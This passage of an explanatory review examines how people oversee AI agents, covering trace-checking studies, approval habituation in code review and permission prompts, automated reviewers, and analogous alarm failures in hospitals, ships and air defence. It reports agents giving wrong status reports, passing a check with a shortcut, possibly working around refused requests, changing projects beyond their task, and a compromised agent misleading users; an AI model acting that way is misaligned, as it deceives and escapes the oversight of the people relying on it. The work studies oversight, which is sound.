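In that last case, checking the basket would have shown that the agent's status report was wrong. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

These figures count failures of the person and the agent together and are not detection rates. Some participants also thought a slightly wrong result was good enough. One knew the agent had found only five of six recipes but was satisfied with that. Nobody did the jobs one at a time for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much handling three at once contributed to the failures.

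The second study tried three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the steps, a text with citations linking each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listing the requirements of the job and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand, and participants judged whether the agent's final answers were correct.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
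|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People judged both right and wrong answers more accurately with the specification, so it did not merely make them more likely to reject answers. But each format had a different set of three questions, and the sets may have differed in difficulty. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 23 judgements.

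The reasons people gave are more informative than the scores. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical, or that they would have done the same. A sensible plan is some evidence that the answer is correct, but little evidence that the agent carried out each step properly. A flowchart shows the plan but not how the agent carried it out, so the developer could approve "look up the original payment, then refund it" without finding out that the agent had looked up the wrong payment.

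### Faster and surer, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it showed the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

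| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48, and neither involved finding an error. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they also rejected two correct answers with the original display but none with the other.

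Catching the same number of errors in less time would be useful, because delegating a job saves no time if checking it takes longer than doing it. People took about 15% less time when they caught the error, but only about 5% less across all judgements. With so few people, both differences could be due to chance.

The change in confidence could cancel this benefit. With the original display, people who wrongly accepted an answer were noticeably less sure than people who rightly accepted one, and such doubts can lead someone to ask a colleague or wait before acting. With the new display, the two groups were about equally sure, so confidence no longer indicated which acceptances were mistakes. The study did not test what people would have done with their doubts, and its estimate of the change in confidence is very uncertain.

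The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, as a real system would often have to, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a tick, falsely indicating that nothing was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Testing a version of the display with the same links but no ticks would show how much the ticks matter.

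Participants could also use the web freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves. That may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they would not check so carefully in everyday life, so real users might depend more on what the display shows.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A supervisor may have to watch what an agent does as well as what it reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent Operator doing eight others. Letting a recording run on counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. The researchers did not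 tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

People avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. They avoided four equally often and two less often. About 11 people encountered each pattern in each condition, so one person changes a pattern's avoidance rate by roughly nine percentage points.

Much of the improvement may be due to the agent. When Operator had worked without a supervisor in an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 of the patterns by itself. On the other five it stopped to ask the user, and those cases say more about what a supervisor contributes:

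| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People often escaped manipulations they had not identified because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This policy is reasonable when stopping has no penalty, as in the experiment, but a developer who stopped her agent at every surprise might never finish the refund system.

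The screen showed the agent's plan as text beside its actions. Most participants switched their attention between the two, and some read only the plan. Eight said that while switching they often missed actions because the page changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out what the agent was doing took attention away from the website.

Participants also looked mainly where the agent went. Two inspected only the browser tab it had opened and never saw the alternatives in other tabs. Another accepted its choice of rubbish bags and realised later that they might be too small. This resembles the attentional tunnelling of Yeh and Wickens's soldiers, except that the agent's own movements acted as the cue, rather than something added to the screen.

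Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising an agent, compared with 59% when working alone. The difference is small and only partly a problem, because someone watching an agent buy one product has less need to notice a false claim about another. It matters more when the supervisor has to judge whether the agent chose well.

Manipulation can come from the agent itself as well as from websites. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was misleading them.

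### Changing the wrong thing after a failure

Supervisors who learn of a failure late may still draw the wrong lesson from it, especially if several agents contributed. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, tested this with a naval strategy game. Each player commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers, one for defending the player's carrier and one for attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the advisers recommended how many aircraft to send, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. The final score reflected all the decisions together.

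Neither adviser was ideal. The best-scoring approach was to send defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to send them immediately and in groups. The attack adviser favoured early attacks, but the timing of attacks mattered less to the score. After a defeat, a player should therefore have questioned the defence advice first.

The analysis covers 26 people who each played six games. After bad results, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defence. After good results, they were more likely to keep the same timing. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of the system, because the score came too late to show which decision had caused the defeat.

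The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The first analysis of attack timing included only games in which the player had kept the same overall defence, which excluded players who corrected their defence instead. A second analysis allowed some changes in defence and gave a similar result, but another part of the paper shows that players who had sent defenders at once and in groups often did change strategy after a defeat. Players might also hold back an attack without blaming an adviser, because it is a sensible way to keep more aircraft for defence. Parakh and Feigh acknowledge that the strategy they call best is only the one that scored highest in these games, and that they have not analysed what players said about the advisers.

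A supervisor who learns of a fault may correct one agent when correcting another would help more. Suppose one agent writes a developer's refund code, another writes the tests, and the accounts department reports double refunds three weeks later. The developer might rewrite her instructions to the coding agent, when it would be more useful to make the testing agent test for double-clicks. Until she does that, the next fault of this kind will also pass the tests.

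### Conditions that nobody has yet combined

None of these experiments puts a supervisor in the developer's full situation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) make a similar complaint about the wider field in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They find that it consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

The most obvious gap is that participants did not have a demanding task to do by hand while supervising agents. The programmers had one job at a time, and the employees with three jobs supervised agents on all of them. Participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) described having to watch an agent that might finish, stall or ask for something at any moment, but they also worked on a single task.

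*Sidekick* (2026) gave its 30 participants a second task. They did two-digit sums while an agent filled in a spreadsheet and deliberately made two errors. Each sum was worth one point, and the researchers set a penalty of 12 points to encourage people to watch for the errors. In pilot tests, smaller penalties had led people to overlook errors, and larger ones had put them off using the agent. This partly supports the view that people adjust their checking to the stakes, although a pilot test is weak evidence. Sums also differ from a report, which the developer has to keep in her head while she looks away.

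Errors were common in all of these studies, and sessions were short. Four of every six programming tasks began with faulty code, and half of the answers in the test of the new display were wrong. No participant worked with a reliable agent for weeks before its first serious mistake, so workplace records are needed to find out whether people review less carefully over such periods.

No experiment varied how often an all-clear was right while keeping the agent's work the same. *Looks Fine to Me* compares a true all-clear with a false one, but it has no group for whom passed checks were right 95% of the time. We therefore can't tell how much a better test suite would increase a developer's willingness to accept the faults it still misses.

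Some participants were good programmers, and the technology workers knew about agents, but none had learned a procedure for overseeing this kind of work or was responsible for what happened afterwards.

One reason for these gaps is that the experiments need many participants. With a single silent fault in each long session, an experimenter would need about 100 people to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points. Comparing two levels of alert validity would take nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 60%. With trained supervisors and half-day sessions, that comparison would take about 100 working days of skilled labour, and varying the second task or the timing of the alerts would take more.

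## Records of how people respond to alerts and approval requests at work

Companies already hold records of how people respond to approval requests at work, and an experimenter would find data on this scale too expensive to collect. A code-hosting site stores the reviews of every proposed change, and the maker of a coding agent can count each click on "approve" or "deny". These logs cover thousands of people over months of ordinary work, where mistakes can do real damage.

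However, a log of the developer's approvals does not show whether she read each command or whether the command was safe. Logs of alerts also leave out problems that raised no alert, such as the double refund that passed every test, so they are much better evidence about compliance than about reliance.

Researchers often search these logs for habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal. A supervisor may approve more requests each month because she has become habituated or because the agent has improved.

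### Four hundred reviewers of agent-written code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people who review AI agents' code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Agents submit pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a project. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or only comment, and can attach inline comments to particular lines. The study covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people over about seven months of 2025. Each person wrote at least ten reviews, and the median was 17.

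The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest with the latest:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points between these extremes. It rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, or by about 6 points if every reviewer counts equally. This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

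More than half of the reviews at every stage were comments without a verdict, so most reviews that did not approve a change did not reject it either. The approval rate counts reviews, not pull requests, so it depends partly on how many rounds of comments a reviewer makes. If she comments in three rounds and then approves the change, one in four of her reviews is an approval. If she raises the same objections in a single round and then approves it, the rate is one in two, and she would look more lenient.

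The median time from opening a pull request to a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had longer backlogs and spent less time actively inspecting each change. Longer backlogs are plausible, but they did not measure active inspection. If a reviewer leaves a change overnight, the log shows a long delay whether they then read it for an hour or approve it in ten seconds.

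### Careless reviewers or better agents?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. The reviewers may have learned that the agents deserve more trust, they may be approving changes under pressure from a backlog, or they may have become habituated. The researchers favour habituation but acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality over time. All four agents they compared received updates during 2025, so the code may have improved.

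In the same projects, approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had evidently not become more lenient about all code. They may have become more lenient about agents' code, but the agents may also have improved, or people may have started giving agents their easier jobs and keeping the harder ones. The size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, which is weak evidence that their difficulty did, since a one-line change to a refund rule can be harder to judge than a thousand lines of formatting.

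The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, and found that approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. These effects are hard to distinguish because each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and 17 reviews are very few for the purpose. Even if experience does raise approval, reviewers may not be scrutinizing the code less. Someone who has worked with an agent for months may give it clearer instructions and more suitable tasks, and so get better code to review.

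The results for individual agents also leave it unclear whether the reviewers or the agents changed. Approval of GitHub Copilot's changes rose by 9.1 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the shifts in approval for Devin, Codex and Cursor could all be due to chance. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by between 8 and 10 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed rather than any single agent, but several agents improving at once would produce the same pattern.

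Yu and colleagues' main argument for habituation is that reviewers who approved more also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the number of comments depends on how many problems a reviewer finds as well as how closely they look, and someone who approves a change usually has less to say about it. If approving reviews had no inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4 throughout, the rise in approvals alone would reduce the average from 1.01 to 0.81 comments, nearly all of the reported decline. Real approvals surely had some comments, so the rise in approvals explains less of the decline than this, but a fairer test would compare comments on early approvals with comments on late ones.

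An example with invented numbers shows why the logs are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes early in the year and another 100 later, and the reviewer gives each change one verdict.

| | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes approved | Approval rate | Faulty share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 28% | 11% |
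| Later, if the agent improved | 41 of 82 | 1 of 18 | 42% | 2% |
| Later, if the reviewer got better at telling good changes from bad | 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 42% | 5% |
| Later, if the reviewer became habituated | 30 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 42% | 29% |

The approval rate is the same in all three later cases, but the faulty share of approved changes falls in two and rises steeply in the other. Researchers could estimate that share by following every approved change for the same number of months and counting the bugs and reversals. They could also ask independent programmers to review a random sample of early and late changes, including ones that nobody approved, without telling them the date or the original decision. This would show whether the agents' submissions, the reviewers, or both had improved. Planting faults would test the reviewers more directly, but open-source volunteers might object.

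### How often users approve a coding agent's requests

Before a coding agent finishes a pull request, it also asks the developer for permission to run individual commands. The best-known figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither explains how Anthropic counted, so the difference may not be a trend.

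Both articles explain or promote a feature that replaces most prompts with an automated check, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that people review prompts badly. Other companies make the same claim with less evidence. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026), written for the makers of the Cursor code editor, says that users stop inspecting requests carefully as approvals accumulate, particularly when they run several agents at once. It gives no approval rate. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

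The 97% figure excludes actions that users had already allowed Claude Code to take without asking. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If the developer allows all commands that run tests, she no longer has to approve them, and the remaining requests should on average be riskier. Her approval rate could then fall just because she had automated the easy decisions.

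Experienced users may also oversee the agent differently. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. They might be watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which would not be clear from approval figures alone. They might also be giving the agent harder jobs that need more correction.

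### When a high approval rate is right

A supervisor who approves 97% of requests might be paying no attention or might be reading every one. If only 2% of requests are harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve 98%.

The approval rate does put a limit on how many harmful requests she can have caught:

share of harmful requests refused ≤ share of all requests refused / share of requests that are harmful.

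A user who refused 3% of requests could have caught every harmful one if no more than 3% were harmful, so you can't tell from her approval rate how attentive she was. If 10% were harmful, she could have caught at most 30% of them, so she must have approved most of them. Nobody has published the share of Claude Code's requests that users ought to refuse.

OpenAI's experience with its coding agent, Codex, shows that a reviewer that never gets tired can still approve almost everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that judged requests to act outside the sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. It approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's staff but refused 90% of artificial requests in which the agent overstepped its instructions. The 99.1% is somewhat inflated as a benchmark because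 the researchers measured it on requests that users had already approved. Even so, people who approved 97% of such requests would be stricter than this reviewer.

Anthropic points out that the same users who refuse only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts reject 39% of the plans it presents. This shows that they are willing to say no, and it is consistent with their reading plans more carefully. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in many more ways than a single command. A developer might reject a plan because she prefers another design, and she loses little by asking for a new one, so the two rates would differ even if she read everything with equal care.

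### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, and the testers did not know what the study was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest evidence from coding agents to a direct measurement of habituation, because the alerts were known to matter and the response to them weakened. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

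The article does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so their sensitivity (d′) and criterion are unknown. If they refused about 3% of safe commands, as ordinary users did, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, which would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and very reluctant to refuse anything. This is a rough guess because it combines two different groups.

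The testers also had less at stake than the developer, since they knew they were being evaluated and were not working on their own projects. But she would have seen far more than 50 prompts.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. People therefore approve some harmful actions in their own work. The 6.3% is not the rate in ordinary sessions, because the company looked only at flagged ones. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs.

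### Prescribing alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with similar problems for decades. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Overrides are very common, and researchers can sometimes use the patient's records to judge whether they were justified.

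In a 2018 study, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined three years of medication alerts at a large American teaching hospital. Doctors and other staff overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the types of alert in the study, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the rate varied widely by type. It was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only about 2% for alerts recommending a different drug or dose because of poor kidney function.

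A hospital that tried to reduce every kind of override would therefore interfere with many sound decisions. It would do better to remove most of the duplicate-drug alerts and find out why staff ignore the kidney warnings. They may have grown used to the warnings, but they may also disagree with the recommended dose or not know how the drug affects the kidneys.

An appropriate override does not prove that the doctor read the alert, either. A doctor who overrode every duplicate-drug alert without reading it would be right 98% of the time. This might even be a sensible policy, depending on how much harm the other 2% caused. Habituation becomes a problem when the doctor also overrides the kidney warning without reading it, because it appears in a similar box.

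Evidence of habituation must show that responses weaken with repetition. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to accept alerts when they received more of them, particularly when more were repeats. Part of this decline is probably justified, since a doctor who has already considered a warning about a patient learns little from seeing it again. A developer has similar reasons to approve, without much scrutiny, an AI agent's fifth request to delete the same scratch database, as long as it is the same database.

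Bedside monitors produce even more false alarms than prescribing software does. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite estimates that 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid and that intensive-care nurses may face up to 350 alarms per bed per day. They also cite evidence that staff respond more slowly to real events as a result. This delay is a better sign of harmful habituation than the number of ignored alarms, because real events need a response.

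### Alerts in security operations centres

In a security operations centre, analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, which found that teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and say that 83% are false positives. These figures come from a vendor and rely on the teams' own estimates, so they are not a measured error rate. The 83% is the share of alerts that are false, rather than the share of harmless events that trigger alerts, so it corresponds to a positive predictive value of 17%.

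Analysts may not have had time to open many of the 67%, and leaving those alerts unopened is neither justified dismissal nor habituation. On these figures, a team can deal with about 1,480 alerts a day, and only about 760 of the day's alerts are real. Analysts who could pick out the real ones could investigate them all and still leave two-thirds of the alerts untouched, while analysts who picked at random would miss about 510 real ones a day. The harm from the backlog therefore depends on how well analysts choose, which these figures don't measure.

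Conklin and colleagues cite research in which analysts rationally learn to ignore whole classes of alerts that harmless local activity explains. For example, an alert about a large night-time data transfer may be correct every time, even though the transfer is only the backup running. But an attacker might also copy data at night, so ignoring the alert is justified if the analyst knows the backup caused it, but not if she has merely stopped looking at alerts of that type.

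Conklin and colleagues describe a hypothetical submarine technician whose display mixes signs of a serious intrusion with notices about outdated printer software and faults that will never clear. The technician learns which alerts are almost always harmless and eventually treats the whole display as background noise. In this way, a series of justified dismissals could turn into habituation. A supervisor of AI agents faces the same risk if requests to read a file and requests to delete a customer database look alike and arrive in the same panel.

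| Setting | Number of alerts or decisions | Share approved or dismissed | Was correctness known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of agent-written code | 11,429 reviews | 28% approved in the first tenth, 42% in the last | No |
| Claude Code permission prompts in ordinary use | Not published | 93% approved in one report, 97% in another | No |
| Dangerous commands planted among Claude Code prompts | 1,053 | 86% approved | Yes |
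| Codex requests reviewed by another AI agent | Not published | 99.1% approved | Partly; users had approved the requests |
| Hospital prescribing alerts | Three years of alerts at one hospital | 73% overridden, for three common types | Yes, afterwards; about 60% of overrides of all types were appropriate |
| Bedside alarms in intensive care | Up to 350 per bed per day | Not reported | Yes, in studies of clinical alarms; 85% to 99.4% were invalid |
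| Security operations centres | 4,484 per team per day | 67% not dealt with | Only by the teams' own estimate; 83% false |

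## Interviews, user reports and accident investigations

Interviewers can ask supervisors what they read and believed, which approval logs don't show. Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct this from recordings and testimony. But both methods cover few cases, and those cases are not a random sample.

### How developers divide up the work of oversight

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They recruited professional contacts and asked them to suggest others. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, partly because those elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential projects. All 17 used agents for their jobs at least weekly, and most were very experienced programmers.

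The researchers describe four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, for instance by listing things it may never delete. They plan the job with the agent, often splitting it into pieces small enough to test separately. They may watch the agent while it runs, and they review its work afterwards. This division comes partly from the interviewers' questions about what people did before, during and after a run.

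Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's results. Most never chose to look at its reasoning during a run, and the few who did mostly skimmed it. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks were small. A developer who will read the result of a two-minute job anyway gains little by watching. She would gain more during an afternoon-long rewrite of the refund system, when an early mistake can affect everything after it. Stepping in halfway didn't always work. One participant found that a redirected agent never got back on track, so they had to stop it, change the instructions and start again.

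Some developers relied on rough cues instead of watching the agent. They took an unusually long run or a conversation with many turns as a sign that the agent had lost track of the task. These cues take almost no effort to check and do not depend on what the agent reports about its own work. They help identify an agent that is stuck, but they miss one that is quickly and confidently wrong, because code that pays a refund twice, for example, takes no longer to write than the correct code.

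Participants also took shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When tests failed, they used the failures to decide which code to read, which works only if the failures point to the right file.

These users trusted the agent most readily on subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, although both agents could have misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

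One participant read and approved every line of code for serious systems, while others checked much less when building a prototype. When an agent fixes one problem, it may alter something else, so careful reviewers feel they have to read the whole change again after each fix.

### Clicking through familiar requests

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews and a survey that asked specifically about permission requests. Between June and August 2026, the researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners recruited through their own professional networks, half of whom worked in Sweden. They then surveyed 115 people reached through industry contacts, Reddit and other social media, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

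One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". Another described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. A third objected to clicking every ten seconds and sometimes turned the requests off. Someone with three hours left before a deadline would test that the result worked and ship it without reading anything.

| Survey answer | Share of 107 respondents |
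|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Most respondents therefore say that they save their attention for the requests that could do most harm, as the calculation of when to check recommends. But they may not recognise those requests when they appear. Anthropic's paid testers could also have saved their attention for the most harmful requests, yet 86% of them approved the dangerous command.

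Answers also varied with the question. Elsewhere in the survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, and only 25% said their attention was limited or had declined. Yet fewer than half had said they read the requests carefully, and 34% had reported becoming less careful. Such percentages give a general picture of people's habits, but small differences between them mean little.

The survey seems to contradict the Microsoft interviews on real-time monitoring. About 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during a run, while 40% let agents run with little active monitoring. But someone can interrupt an agent occasionally without watching it constantly, and the same person may supervise a database change closely and leave an agent alone to write tests. The tools also changed a lot in the year between the two sets of interviews.

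Refusing an agent's requests can create a misleading signal. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and it then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals, but it might have found a legitimate alternative, and the lack of further requests didn't show which had happened. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Those changes were within its permissions, so it didn't need to ask.

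### The right answer from the wrong fly

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. A team there tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary analyses in a way scientists would accept. Passi also worked on the Microsoft interviews, so the two studies are not fully independent.

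In one test, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. It produced a tidy file, and its figures fell within the automatic check's margin of error. The team found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps and saw that it had used one fly to stand for the whole group.

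If five flies slow down by 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 millimetres per second, the average is 4. An agent that copies the third fly's value to the others also gets 4, but copying the first fly's value would give 1 and fail the check. A check of the final number can therefore pass a method that would fail on most other data. The shortcut also removes the differences between flies, which a biologist needs to judge whether the light has an effect.

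The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described a subtler error. In another test, the agent labels each video frame according to whether a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging. Some programming languages count list items from 0 and others from 1, so moving data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. Most labels are still correct, because the shift produces a wrong label only where a swing begins or ends. If a full step takes 15 frames, 2 labels in 15 are wrong, and someone who checked five frames at random would miss the problem about half the time.

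Ryo's own cue was a graph of the two front legs. A fly's front legs alternate when it walks, so if the lines on the graph don't alternate, the agent is probably analysing the wrong data. He could check this at a glance, using what he knows about flies rather than what the agent reports. The shop's developer could similarly compare the day's refunds with the value of the goods returned. But Ryo's graph would not reveal the one-frame shift, and a few double refunds could go unnoticed in a daily total.

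### Why 290 reports do not give a rate

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it caused damage.

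User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the approval request was uninformative; a few reports involved both. Nobody reviewed the actions that were approved automatically, so those cases don't show how well people spot a bad request. An uninformative request does reach a person, but reading it carefully may not help. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

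The reports show that these failures happen, but not how often. Roughly,

number of reports = number of sessions × harms per session × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it publicly.

Researchers know only the number of reports. Claude Code appears in 97 and GitHub Copilot in 28, but a difference in any of the four factors could explain the gap. Zhong and colleagues also excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, and people don't report harmful commands that they refused in time.

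It is equally hard to tell how risky automatic approval is. It was a factor in 28% of the reports, and by June 2026 about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The two figures do not cover the same tools, period and kinds of work, so their similarity does not show that automatic approval added little risk. People may also use it mainly for projects they would not mind losing, where they would be less likely to report damage.

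In 83% of the reports that made clear when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it immediately. The share is probably lower for agents' mistakes in general, because people can't report damage they never discover.

### The Royal Majesty: a warning that lasted a second

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody died, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

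The investigators found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose within about an hour of leaving Bermuda. The receiver beeped for roughly a second and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed alone. Its small display included the letters "DR" from then on. The autopilot kept steering by these positions as if they came from satellites, while wind and current pushed the ship off course for about 34 hours.

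An alarm would have sounded if the GPS position had differed too much from the autopilot's own estimate. But both positions were now calculated from the same heading and speed, so they agreed. The officers plotted the GPS position every hour without checking it against a separate, working radio-navigation receiver. The shallow-water alarm could not help because someone had set it to zero metres.

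On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar echo about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, but it came from a different buoy. The second officer, who took over the watch, did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported lights that did not fit the planned route, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer did not change course, and the ship grounded at about 10:25 p.m.

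The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line lists the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system as part of the probable cause, along with failings by the company. In Meyer's terms, the officers took the absence of an alarm to mean the position was right. The first buoy then seemed to confirm it. By the final evening, the false all-clear had lasted so long that a missing buoy looked more like a problem with the buoy than with the ship's position.

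### The Patriot shootdowns: acting on a false classification

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The signals were prominent and specific, unlike the beep on the Royal Majesty.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, published in 2004, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. The battery sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. After about a minute, the crew fired. The investigators found that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States,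 so the crew had little access to wider information about the airspace.

The crew therefore had two signals that seemed to agree, but the missing reply was weak evidence because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either. They also believed they were the target. If holding fire may mean death, the rule about consequences favours firing even when the probability of a missile is fairly low, but the crew had no good way to estimate that probability.

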